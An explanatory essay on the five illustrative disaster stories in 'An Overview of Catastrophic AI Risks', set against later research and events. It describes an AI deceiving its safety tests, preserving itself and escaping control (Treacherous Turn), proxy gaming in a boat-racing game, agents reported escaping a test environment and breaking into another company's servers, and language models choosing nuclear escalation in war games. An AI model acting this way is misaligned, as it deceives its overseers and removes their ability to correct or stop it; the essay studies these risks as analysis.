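# The illustrative stories in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

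## What are the five stories, and why does the paper contain them?

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" is a 2023 paper about how artificial intelligence could cause very large disasters. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. Most of the paper (the Overview, for short) consists of claims about dangers, historical cases that support those claims, and proposals for reducing the dangers. But five passages, each labelled "Story" and a few hundred words long, describe in the present tense a disaster that has not happened. In these stories, terrorists design a virus with a leaked AI model; armies automate their defences and go to war by accident; companies hand the economy over to machines; executives overrule a colleague who warns them about their next model; and an AI system passes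 its safety tests but later escapes its makers' control.

The first version appeared on 21 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Three weeks earlier the Center had published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Overview explains at length how an AI system might come to kill large numbers of people, which the statement was too short to do.

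The Center also posted the text as a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on large-scale risks. Hendrycks, under the name Dan H, posted the introduction on 22 June as *Catastrophic Risks from AI #1* (2023), and the Center for AI Safety posted the last of the four main chapters on 27 June as *Catastrophic Risks from AI #5* (2023). The authors kept revising the paper until October 2023.

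### Four sources of risk, five stories

The Overview distinguishes two levels of disaster. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. This includes extinction, but also a permanent dystopia in which people would survive with no prospect of escape.

They sort the dangers by cause, citing a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and arrive at four sources:

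- **Malicious use** has an intentional cause. Somebody wants to do harm and uses AI to do it.
- **The AI race** has an environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand decisions to AI, even where every participant would prefer that nobody did.
- **Organizational risks** have an accidental cause. Complex systems fail, and a badly run developer makes failure likelier and worse.
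- **Rogue AIs** have an internal cause. The system itself pursues goals against human interests and escapes human control.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside consider only rogue AI unique to this technology. Malice, competition and accidents have also caused problems in nuclear power, aviation and biology.

Each of the four sources of risk has a chapter that sets out its hazards, tells a story, makes suggestions, and describes in a "Positive Vision" what a world that had dealt with the risk would look like. There are five stories because the chapter on the AI race covers armies first and then companies, and the military part ends with its own story. The authors also think that if an existential catastrophe does happen, the likeliest reason will be that the competitors could not agree to end their race, but they do not link this judgement to the extra story. The chapter probably has two stories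 because a war and an economy need different plots.

| Story | Chapter | Hazard illustrated | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | Malicious use | AI gives extremists the expertise they lack | A virus kills millions |
| Automated Warfare | AI race (military part) | Automated retaliation magnifies a false alarm | A war devastates both sides |
| Autonomous Economy | AI race (end of chapter) | Competition moves work and decisions from people to AI | Humans lose control of AI systems that disregard their wellbeing |
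| Weak Safety Culture | Organizational risks | Executives treat safety as a formality | Terrorists obtain nuclear and biological secrets |
| Treacherous Turn | Rogue AIs | An AI behaves well until it no longer has to | People can hardly stop a system that harms and even kills |

None of the stories ends in human extinction, even though the paper came out soon after a statement about extinction. Bioterrorism and Automated Warfare describe catastrophes in the sense defined above, but humanity might well recover from either. Weak Safety Culture ends even earlier, with a theft of information, leaving out what the thieves do next. Autonomous Economy and Treacherous Turn come closest to an existential catastrophe because in both, people can no longer easily take back control.

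Individual stories also involve more than one of the four sources of risk. The extremists in Bioterrorism get their model through a leak, which is an organizational failure. A malfunction sets off the war, and Weak Safety Culture ends with an act of malicious use. A later chapter on connections between the risks gives an example of this overlap, in which a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions obtains it. Because a single disaster can have several causes, the four labels are best read as places where one might intervene.

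### What the authors wanted the stories to do

According to a footnote, the Overview uses "imagery, stories, and a simplified style" because it was written for a wide audience, while most of its authors' other work is for AI researchers. The stories are also meant to help readers picture the "processes and dynamics" that each chapter discusses, according to the introduction.

Stories can show processes as a series of small decisions, each of which looks sensible to the person making it. A list of hazards can include the automation of military retaliation, but a reader may reasonably wonder why any general would agree to something so dangerous. Stories are most useful for the AI race, where the paper's argument depends on the order of events. One side automates because it expects the other side to, and this leads to an outcome that both had hoped to avoid.

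The Overview also contains many true stories, but they could not have served the same purpose as the invented ones. Its introduction recounts how the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The chapter on malicious use opens with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released poison in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. The chapter on organizational risks opens with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. These cases support individual parts of the argument, such as the claims that some people want to kill large numbers of strangers and that capable organizations can proceed despite evidence of serious flaws. None of the three involved AI, however, so they cannot show how these parts would combine once AI is involved. The invented stories show how they could. Because they are invented,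 they are not evidence, and a reader who doubts a step in one of them has to go back to the surrounding chapter for reasons to believe it.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes its approach as risk management, which means asking "what could go wrong?" before a disaster happens. It does not offer the stories as forecasts, just as an engineer who lists the ways a bridge might fail is not predicting that it will fall down. The paper says that some of the catastrophes it outlines are more likely than others and that some exclude each other. It also acknowledges that the AI systems of 2023 were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk it covers. The stories name no country, company or year, and none comes with an estimate of its probability. It would be a mistake to read them as five episodes of one predicted future, or to judge the paper by whether all five come true.

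The Bioterrorism story leaves out detail for a further reason. According to a short note before it, the story is hypothetical and was kept "somewhat vague" so as not to inspire anyone to act on it. The other four stories have no such note.

The placement of the stories also supports the paper's policy argument. Suggestions come soon after most of them, so a reader meets each proposal with a particular failure in mind. After the two stories about competition, the paper proposes that a human should always make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. After Weak Safety Culture, it recommends an internal audit team that reports directly to the board of directors. After Treacherous Turn, it advises against putting AI in places where shutting it down would be extremely damaging, such as critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety's *ai risk*, a short web summary of the same risks, also pairs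 dangers with remedies. For the AI race, it suggests safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

### The hazards that have no story

The five stories cannot cover everything in the four chapters, and some chapters have larger gaps than others. The chapter on malicious use discusses four hazards but has a story only for bioterrorism.

One of the remaining three is that people might deliberately release AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives the example of ChaosGPT, which appeared a month after the language model GPT-4 came out. An open-source project turned the model into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", and it looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AIs and posted on Twitter. It was too weak to do any damage. The paper warns about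 more capable successors, and adds that the people who release them might not be terrorists but people who believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir or that chatbots deserve freedom.

There is no story about persuasion either. The concern is that AI could write disinformation tailored to each reader, or exploit people's trust in chatbots they regard as friends, until citizens no longer agree on enough facts to make decisions together.

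The most significant omission from the stories is the concentration of power. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" argues that surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a small group make its rule permanent, partly because an AI system, unlike a dictator, does not die and leave an opening for reform. A permanent dystopia is one of the paper's two examples of an existential catastrophe, yet none of the stories depicts a human tyranny. The omission also matters in practice, because the bioterrorism story makes a strong case for keeping powerful models in few hands and monitoring their users. Someone who reads only the story would miss the chapter's warning that this response could go too far and prepare the way for a totalitarian state.

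The chapter on rogue AI has no stories about proxy gaming or goal drift. Proxy gaming occurs when a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for what its designers want without achieving what they want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over, and it never finished the race. Goal drift is a change in a system's goals over time. It can happen through what the paper calls "intrinsification", in which a means becomes an end, as when a person who first wanted money for what it could buy comes to want it for its own sake. The paper describes its discussion of goal drift as its most speculative, which may be one reason that goal drift has no story.

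Elements of both ideas still appear in Treacherous Turn. The company uses safety tests as a proxy for good intentions, and the AI learns to pass them without becoming well-intentioned. Its wish to survive also seems like a means that has become an end, although the story doesn't describe how that happened.

The story in the chapter on organizational risks, Weak Safety Culture, also fits its chapter imperfectly, though the mismatch is less obvious. The chapter covers risks with accidental causes, and its examples include true accidents, such as a coding error at OpenAI that reversed a language model's training signal one night and led the model to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The story contains no such error. People make a series of deliberate decisions and criminals take advantage of the result, so the story illustrates the conditions that make accidents likely better than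 it illustrates an accident.

### How the stories changed between June and October 2023

The forum posts of June 2023 contain an early version of the text. Between that version and the one from October, the arguments changed far more than the stories. The October version adds a passage on AI systems that carry out AI research, with the example of 10,000 artificial researchers working at a hundred times human speed. It also expands the examples of selfish traits, which the paper defines as traits that spread an AI's influence at human expense, whether or not the AI intends harm. Finally, it adds an international off-switch and legal liability for companies that rent out computing power to the suggestions on rogue AI.

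Automated Warfare, Autonomous Economy and Weak Safety Culture did not change in these revisions. Bioterrorism changed by a few words at most, and its plot is the same.

Only Treacherous Turn changed in substance. In the June version, the AI "had developed and retained a goal of self-preservation", and it behaved helpfully because a shutdown would have kept it from achieving an unspecified "ultimate goal". Survival was at least partly a means to that goal. The October version drops the ultimate goal. Self-preservation is now an "intrinsic goal", something the AI wants for its own sake, and it explicitly persists despite further training.

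The later text also changes why the AI is hard to switch off. In the earlier text, the AI has gained influence, and so many variants are running around the world that a shutdown would be extremely costly. In the later text, a shutdown is costly simply because so many people use the system, and they supervise it less because they have come to trust it. The revised AI has to do less to secure its position because its popularity largely protects it from being shut down. This brings the story closer to the gradual dependence described in Autonomous Economy.

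## How do attackers get dangerous help from AI in the stories on bioterrorism and weak safety culture?

In the Bioterrorism story, the attackers have their own copy of an AI model, so nobody can monitor what they ask it or take it away from them. In the Weak Safety Culture story, the attackers use a model that a company still runs and can change, but the company makes poor use of that control.

### From a leak to a pandemic

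A biotechnology startup builds a bioengineering model that it says will find cures for known and unknown diseases, and it gives the model only to approved researchers. Within weeks, the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has spent years trying to engineer a virus that would kill large numbers of people, but its members lack the expertise. They use the leaked model to design the virus, learn how to make it, and get around the legal and monitoring obstacles to obtaining materials. They release the virus in several places. It has a long incubation period, so it spreads for months before anyone notices. By then it has infected millions of people, most of whom will die.

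The story deliberately leaves out the pathogen's name and what the group had been getting wrong. This is sensible, but it means the story covers the most doubtful step, from having the model to having the virus, in only a couple of sentences.

To prevent leaks, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which a developer checks who its users are and lets them reach the model only through a cloud service. The startup's approach is much weaker. It chooses its users carefully but gives them the program itself, so a single careless or malicious recipient can make it public. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before they open-source it.

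"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also proposes removing biological data from the training of general-purpose AI, or removing biological capabilities from the finished system. This would not have helped with the startup's model, which is valuable only because it can do biology.

Since the virus spreads unnoticed for months, early detection might have saved many lives. The *Overview* suggests monitoring wastewater for pathogens, along with better protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. These measures would work whether or not the attackers had used AI. Biosecurity researchers interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* thought most of the useful work on biological risk was of this kind. They also favoured checking orders for synthetic DNA against lists of dangerous sequences, which the *Overview* mentions but leaves out of its suggestions.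 When the article appeared in early 2026, no US rule required such checks.

Finally, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes making developers legally liable for the harm their systems do. A startup could never pay damages for millions of deaths, so liability would probably work mostly through insurers, who would want to know how the startup stored and shared its model before selling it a policy.

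### Can AI coach a beginner?

The extremists use the leaked model to design a new virus and to guide unskilled people through making it. The evidence on these two uses is quite different.

The Overview cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and argues that guidance from AI assistants could increase the number with the skills by orders of magnitude. Results from some written tests are consistent with this. Transformer reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting in virology.

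The results were different for laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

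Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they did it about six days sooner on average. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

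The trial makes the story's easy success look less plausible, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped. Experts and forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also cannot show what later models can do. Its participants last used AI in August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. The participants also used general-purpose chatbots, whereas the story's extremists have a specialized bioengineering model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

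The extremists also differ from the participants in having worked on the problem for years rather than weeks, which should help them. But they would have to set up a laboratory and find materials in secret, difficulties the trial left out.

### Can AI design a new pathogen?

When it comes to design, biological design tools are a bigger concern than chatbots. These are AI systems trained on biological data that can predict the structures of proteins or propose new ones. According to Transformer, most of them are open-source and have no safeguards, so extremists wouldn't need to wait for a leak. But the tools are hard to use without training. The article's author, who has a PhD in neuroscience, struggled to interpret a search result from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. This difficulty could soon matter less, because one researcher expected AI agents to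 start running the tools for users and explaining the results in ordinary language. Such an agent would combine the two jobs that the story gives to a single model.

Developers now publish judgements about how close their models are to such abilities. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, explains CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

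Throughout 2026, Anthropic placed its leading models between CB-1 and CB-2. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in June, and Claude Opus 5 in July. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's system card in September. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

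The extremists' new virus would belong under CB-2, and they are much less capable than the well-resourced team that the threshold describes. So by Anthropic's judgement, the public models of late 2026 could not do what the story requires. But the margin may be thin. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A leaked model might well lack safeguards. Measurement is also a problem. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that dangerous ability is harder to observe and measure in biology than in hacking.

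Some of the Overview's remedies are already in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the generally available one. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an equivalent of capability removal, saying that model is weaker at biology and hacking partly because Anthropic avoided training it on relevant material. Companies that screen requests will still sometimes make mistakes, because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

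### How a company talks itself into a disaster

In Weak Safety Culture, the model's owner has several chances to prevent the harm, and most of the story takes place in meetings.

An AI company is deciding whether to train a new model. Its chief risk officer, hired only to comply with regulation, points out that the previous model was already worryingly good at hacking. The officer says the safeguards are promising but not robust enough for a much more capable system. The other executives disagree. One says competitors have done much less, and another says the safeguards will have improved by the time of release. Outnumbered, the chief risk officer reluctantly signs off.

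A few months after the release, police arrest a hacker who used the model to attack a large bank. The attack failed, but this relatively inexperienced hacker had got further than anyone before. The company blocks the specific kind of help that the hacker received but makes no fundamental improvements.

When the company considers an even larger model, the chief risk officer asks for a delay so research on safeguards can catch up. The executives reply that the hacker failed and that they fixed the problem quickly. The chief executive recalls hearing the same warning before, and says "it turned out to be fine". The chief risk officer resigns but says nothing in public, because the company made all employees sign a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor approves the plan. A month after the new model's release, it emerges that terrorists have used it to break into government systems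 and steal nuclear and biological secrets. Officials detect the breach too late to stop the information from spreading.

The bank attack is a near miss, and the executives draw the wrong lesson from it. The bank's defences held against this particular hacker, but the hacker's progress shows how much the model could help a beginner. The executives needed to know that before building a stronger model.

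### The space shuttle and the lesson of near misses

The Overview cites a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan in its discussion of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In a later essay, *System Effects*, Vaughan compares the disaster with the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, people at NASA became more confident that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

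She gives several reasons why the warnings became less convincing. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Other incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became so common that it looked like normal operation. The executives in the story reason similarly when they point to their quick fix and say that some problems can't be foreseen. The official investigation of Challenger found that NASA had taken growing risks "because they got away with it the last time", which is close to what the fictional chief executive says.

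Experiments suggest that this mistake is common. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers tend to count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. But the effect depends on how people interpret the event. An abstract quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reports that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. If the chief risk officer had persuaded the others to see the bank attack as a disaster that almost happened, they might have been more careful.

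The executives have a weaker excuse than NASA did. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal failure, and those flights were at least some evidence about the next one. The AI company makes each model more capable than the last, so one safe release is much weaker evidence about what will happen after the next.

The story is also simpler than Vaughan's account. Its executives hear a clear warning and dismiss it, whereas she argues that at NASA the belief that it was safe to fly had spread throughout the agency, and people who had followed all the rules thought they had done everything they could. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, but it lost Columbia 17 years later for similar organizational reasons. Vaughan's work suggests that new people in the same organization could well make the same mistake, while a reader of Weak Safety Culture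 might conclude that the company needed better executives.

### Why the chief risk officer fails

The story on weak safety culture ends in malicious use, but it still fits reasonably well in a chapter about accidents because the theft, though deliberate on the terrorists' part, is an unintended failure of the company's safeguards. The story's main lesson is also about the company, because the company could have delayed the model but had no influence over the terrorists' motives.

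Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies appoint a chief risk officer and that this officer carefully review decisions to train or deploy AI. But the company in the story just before this recommendation already has a chief risk officer, who reviews the decision and mistakenly approves it.

The officer lacks power. According to Vaughan, NASA's internal safety staff also lacked power because they depended on the rest of the agency for money and authority. After Challenger, investigators called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all safety work. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority.

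The Overview's other proposals would strengthen the officer's position. Internal auditors could tell the board about the disagreement, so the board wouldn't have to rely on the chief executive. Companies would also have to provide evidence that a model is safe before training it. In the story, the officer has to prove from limited testing that the next model is dangerous, and loses the argument. If the executives had to prove that it was safe, the same uncertainty would count against them. Appointing a chief risk officer makes sense alongside these measures, but the story gives good reason to doubt that it would achieve much alone.

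### What has happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

The silent resignation partly resembles a practice at OpenAI that was reported almost a year after "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" was published. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. The company dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it. The agreements did not keep everyone quiet, as at least one researcher refused to sign, and the practice ended once it became public.

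A dispute in October 2026 is harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

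The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and they say in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

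The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to enforce rules on confidential information, even against people who work on safety. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make others more cautious about raising concerns. Unlike the officer in the story, the three researchers made their case in public.

Other events go against the story. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require this restriction, according to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card. In June, the company made a model of the same class generally available, with additional safeguards. The fictional chief risk officer asked for roughly this kind of delay, prompted by hacking ability and leaving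 time to improve the protections.

Both companies also gave outside organizations access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

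These evaluators are better placed than the chief risk officer, who could neither persuade colleagues nor speak publicly. They may also avoid a weakness that Vaughan found at NASA. An outside safety panel there was independent, but it inspected too rarely and heard about problems only if NASA's engineers already considered them serious. Evaluators who work inside a company have a better chance of finding problems themselves, but the company's executives still decide whether to release a model.

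## How do people lose control in the stories on warfare, the economy and a deceptive AI?

In the stories on warfare, the economy and a deceptive AI, people hand decisions to AI systems and then find they cannot take those decisions back. Generals hand over decisions because they fear an enemy, companies because they fear their competitors, and the users of the deceptive AI because it has been so helpful. In Bioterrorism and Weak Safety Culture, by contrast, people cause the harm with the help of AI.

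### Automated Warfare

In the warfare story, militaries give AI systems military intelligence about their opponents and ask for plans. The plans turn out better than those of human officers, so the systems gain influence. Then a new technology makes surprise attacks faster and stealthier. Military leaders worry that an enemy could cripple them before they had time to respond, so they reluctantly let AI control more and more of the retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One day a system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates at once. The other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began.

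Whether an agreement could have prevented this depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) compare several rankings for the race to build AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Two of these also fit automated retaliation. In the table, a higher number means a better outcome for that side.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
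|---|---|---|
| Neither side automates | 3 | 5 |
| Only this side automates | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides automate | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other side automates | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by automating, however much it trusts the other to hold back, so both automate and get 2 when they could have had 3. In the stag hunt, automating is better only if the other side is likely to automate too. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers only to show the order of preference, so the exact threshold means little, but any numbers in that order give one.

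The two cases therefore need different treaties. With verification, each side can see what the other is doing, which can be enough in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even if it knew the other was complying, so a treaty also needs enforcement, such as severe economic sanctions, to remove the incentive to cheat.

The leaders in the story seem to be in a stag hunt, since their main problem is distrust. But with the new weapon, an enemy that kept people in charge of its retaliation could still launch a surprise attack, so proof of its restraint would be only partly reassuring. An agreement would probably have to limit the weapon as well. Inspectors would also find it harder to check whether a person must approve a strike, which depends on software and procedure, than to count missiles.

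Hendrycks and colleagues support the story with two real events. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on, although protocol required him to treat it as real. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, but the market soon recovered and there was little lasting harm. The story combines a false alarm like the one in 1983 with a chain reaction like the one in 2010, but nobody stops it and there is no recovery.

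Researchers have since tested how language models behave in simulated crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

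Payne's games also included accidents. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew that this was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Accidents led to both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini started one deliberately.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that models chose nuclear strikes much less often than they did in Payne's games. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, in many variations and five times each, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of responses, but no model chose a strike in more than 1.9%. One likely reason is that Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, whereas Payne's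 models played long contests that they could lose. Pressure did matter in Payne's games, where GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Jensen and colleagues also found that all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, which would make it hard for a commander to know what to expect.

Some of this behaviour may be easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) simulated a 14-day crisis and cut the average escalation score by 48% just by making the model's output less random. Asking the model to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57%. However, they tested only one small model, and some escalation remained.

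All three experiments are more relevant to the beginning of the story, where AI gives advice, than to the end. The war starts because a system with the authority to fire mistakenly detects an attack, and a cautious AI adviser would not prevent that.

Governments have at least promised to keep this authority in human hands for nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, and the United States repeated its commitment in May 2026. But they have not agreed on definitions, and the major powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted in December 2025, demands human control over nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with the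 United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), no nuclear-weapon state supported it. Several opponents had already made a similar promise, so they probably objected more to outside rules than to human control.

The promises also cover only nuclear weapons, which the story never mentions, and conventional or cyber attacks could escalate in the same way. The story's opening step resembles current practice. The Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, according to the military affairs site War on the Rocks, though that is still far from automatic retaliation.

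### Autonomous Economy

In the story about the economy, people hand over control gradually, without any malfunction. They let AI draft their emails, and because it does the job well, they give it more work with less supervision. Companies that automate whole departments gain an advantage, so their rivals follow. AI systems increasingly deal with one another, and business becomes too fast for people to keep up with, so companies have reason to hand over still more. Eventually AI runs the entire economy. People have little reason to learn anything, and they lose the ability to look after themselves. AI companions replace much of their contact with each other, and some people come to believe that AIs deserve rights. When the systems begin to pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing, people cannot switch them off or manage without them.

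Hendrycks and colleagues explain this as natural selection, which can happen without anyone intending the result. According to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates. AI seems to meet all three conditions. Developers build systems with different features, they base new models on successful ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

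Even a small advantage can be decisive. Suppose one variant of an AI assistant has 1% of the market and a rival has the other 99%, and the variant's numbers grow 10% more than the rival's each round, which might be a product release. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 24 rounds the variant still has only about 9% of the market, so someone who checked then might see little cause for concern. The variant reaches half the market after about 48 rounds, since 1.1 to the power of 48 is about 97, and 90% after about 71.

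But the calculation is the same for any trait, and an unusually honest assistant would spread just as fast if customers preferred it. So the argument also depends on selfish traits being an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI that merely avoids getting caught has more options than one that never breaks the law, and that people will be reluctant to switch off an AI they find charming. They define selfishness so broadly that an AI that does exactly what its owner asked counts as selfish if it puts people out of work. Many commercially successful systems could be selfish in that sense, but the story's ending depends on much more worrying traits, such as deception and self-preservation.

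One might also object that people, unlike nature, can choose which AIs to copy, so AI companies could select for friendliness as dog breeders have long done. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that competition leaves people with only "nominal influence". They point out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit but adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise money, and that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to focus on safety, also came to see commercial products as necessary.

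These examples show that competition can change how a company is run, but not that it makes products more deceptive. A customer who catches an assistant lying has a good reason to switch to another, so the reply is most convincing for traits that customers enjoy or cannot detect. Governments can also change which traits are profitable, and the safety regulation that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is meant to do this.

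*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a later paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, does not depend on AIs having selfish traits. It argues that incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that society depends on, even without overtly hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, each AI might do what its users intend while competition and failures of coordination still move power from people to machines. This argument is stronger than the story's because it doesn't need the doubtful step of selfish traits. The problem it describes is also harder to solve, since making every individual AI well-behaved would not be enough.

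*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more ordinary way people could lose out, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic necessities. In the story on the economy, AI takes care of almost everything, and people decline because they have nothing left to do. Guaranteed incomes would help people who had lost their wages, but would not preserve their skills or their control over the economy.

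*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The same criticism applies to Autonomous Economy, in which nobody resists. People who were losing their jobs and influence might strike, riot or vote for strict limits on AI, and any of these could slow its development. They might also act too late, or countries without such limits might pull ahead. But a slow loss of control gives people more chances to react than a war that lasts minutes.

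### Treacherous Turn

In the last of the three stories, a company that takes safety seriously trains a powerful new system in long virtual exercises that teach it to plan. The system comes to understand that it is an AI in training. The company tests whether it copies biases from its data, takes more power than it needs, and generally behaves as people intend. Whenever it fails a test, the company trains it further until it passes.

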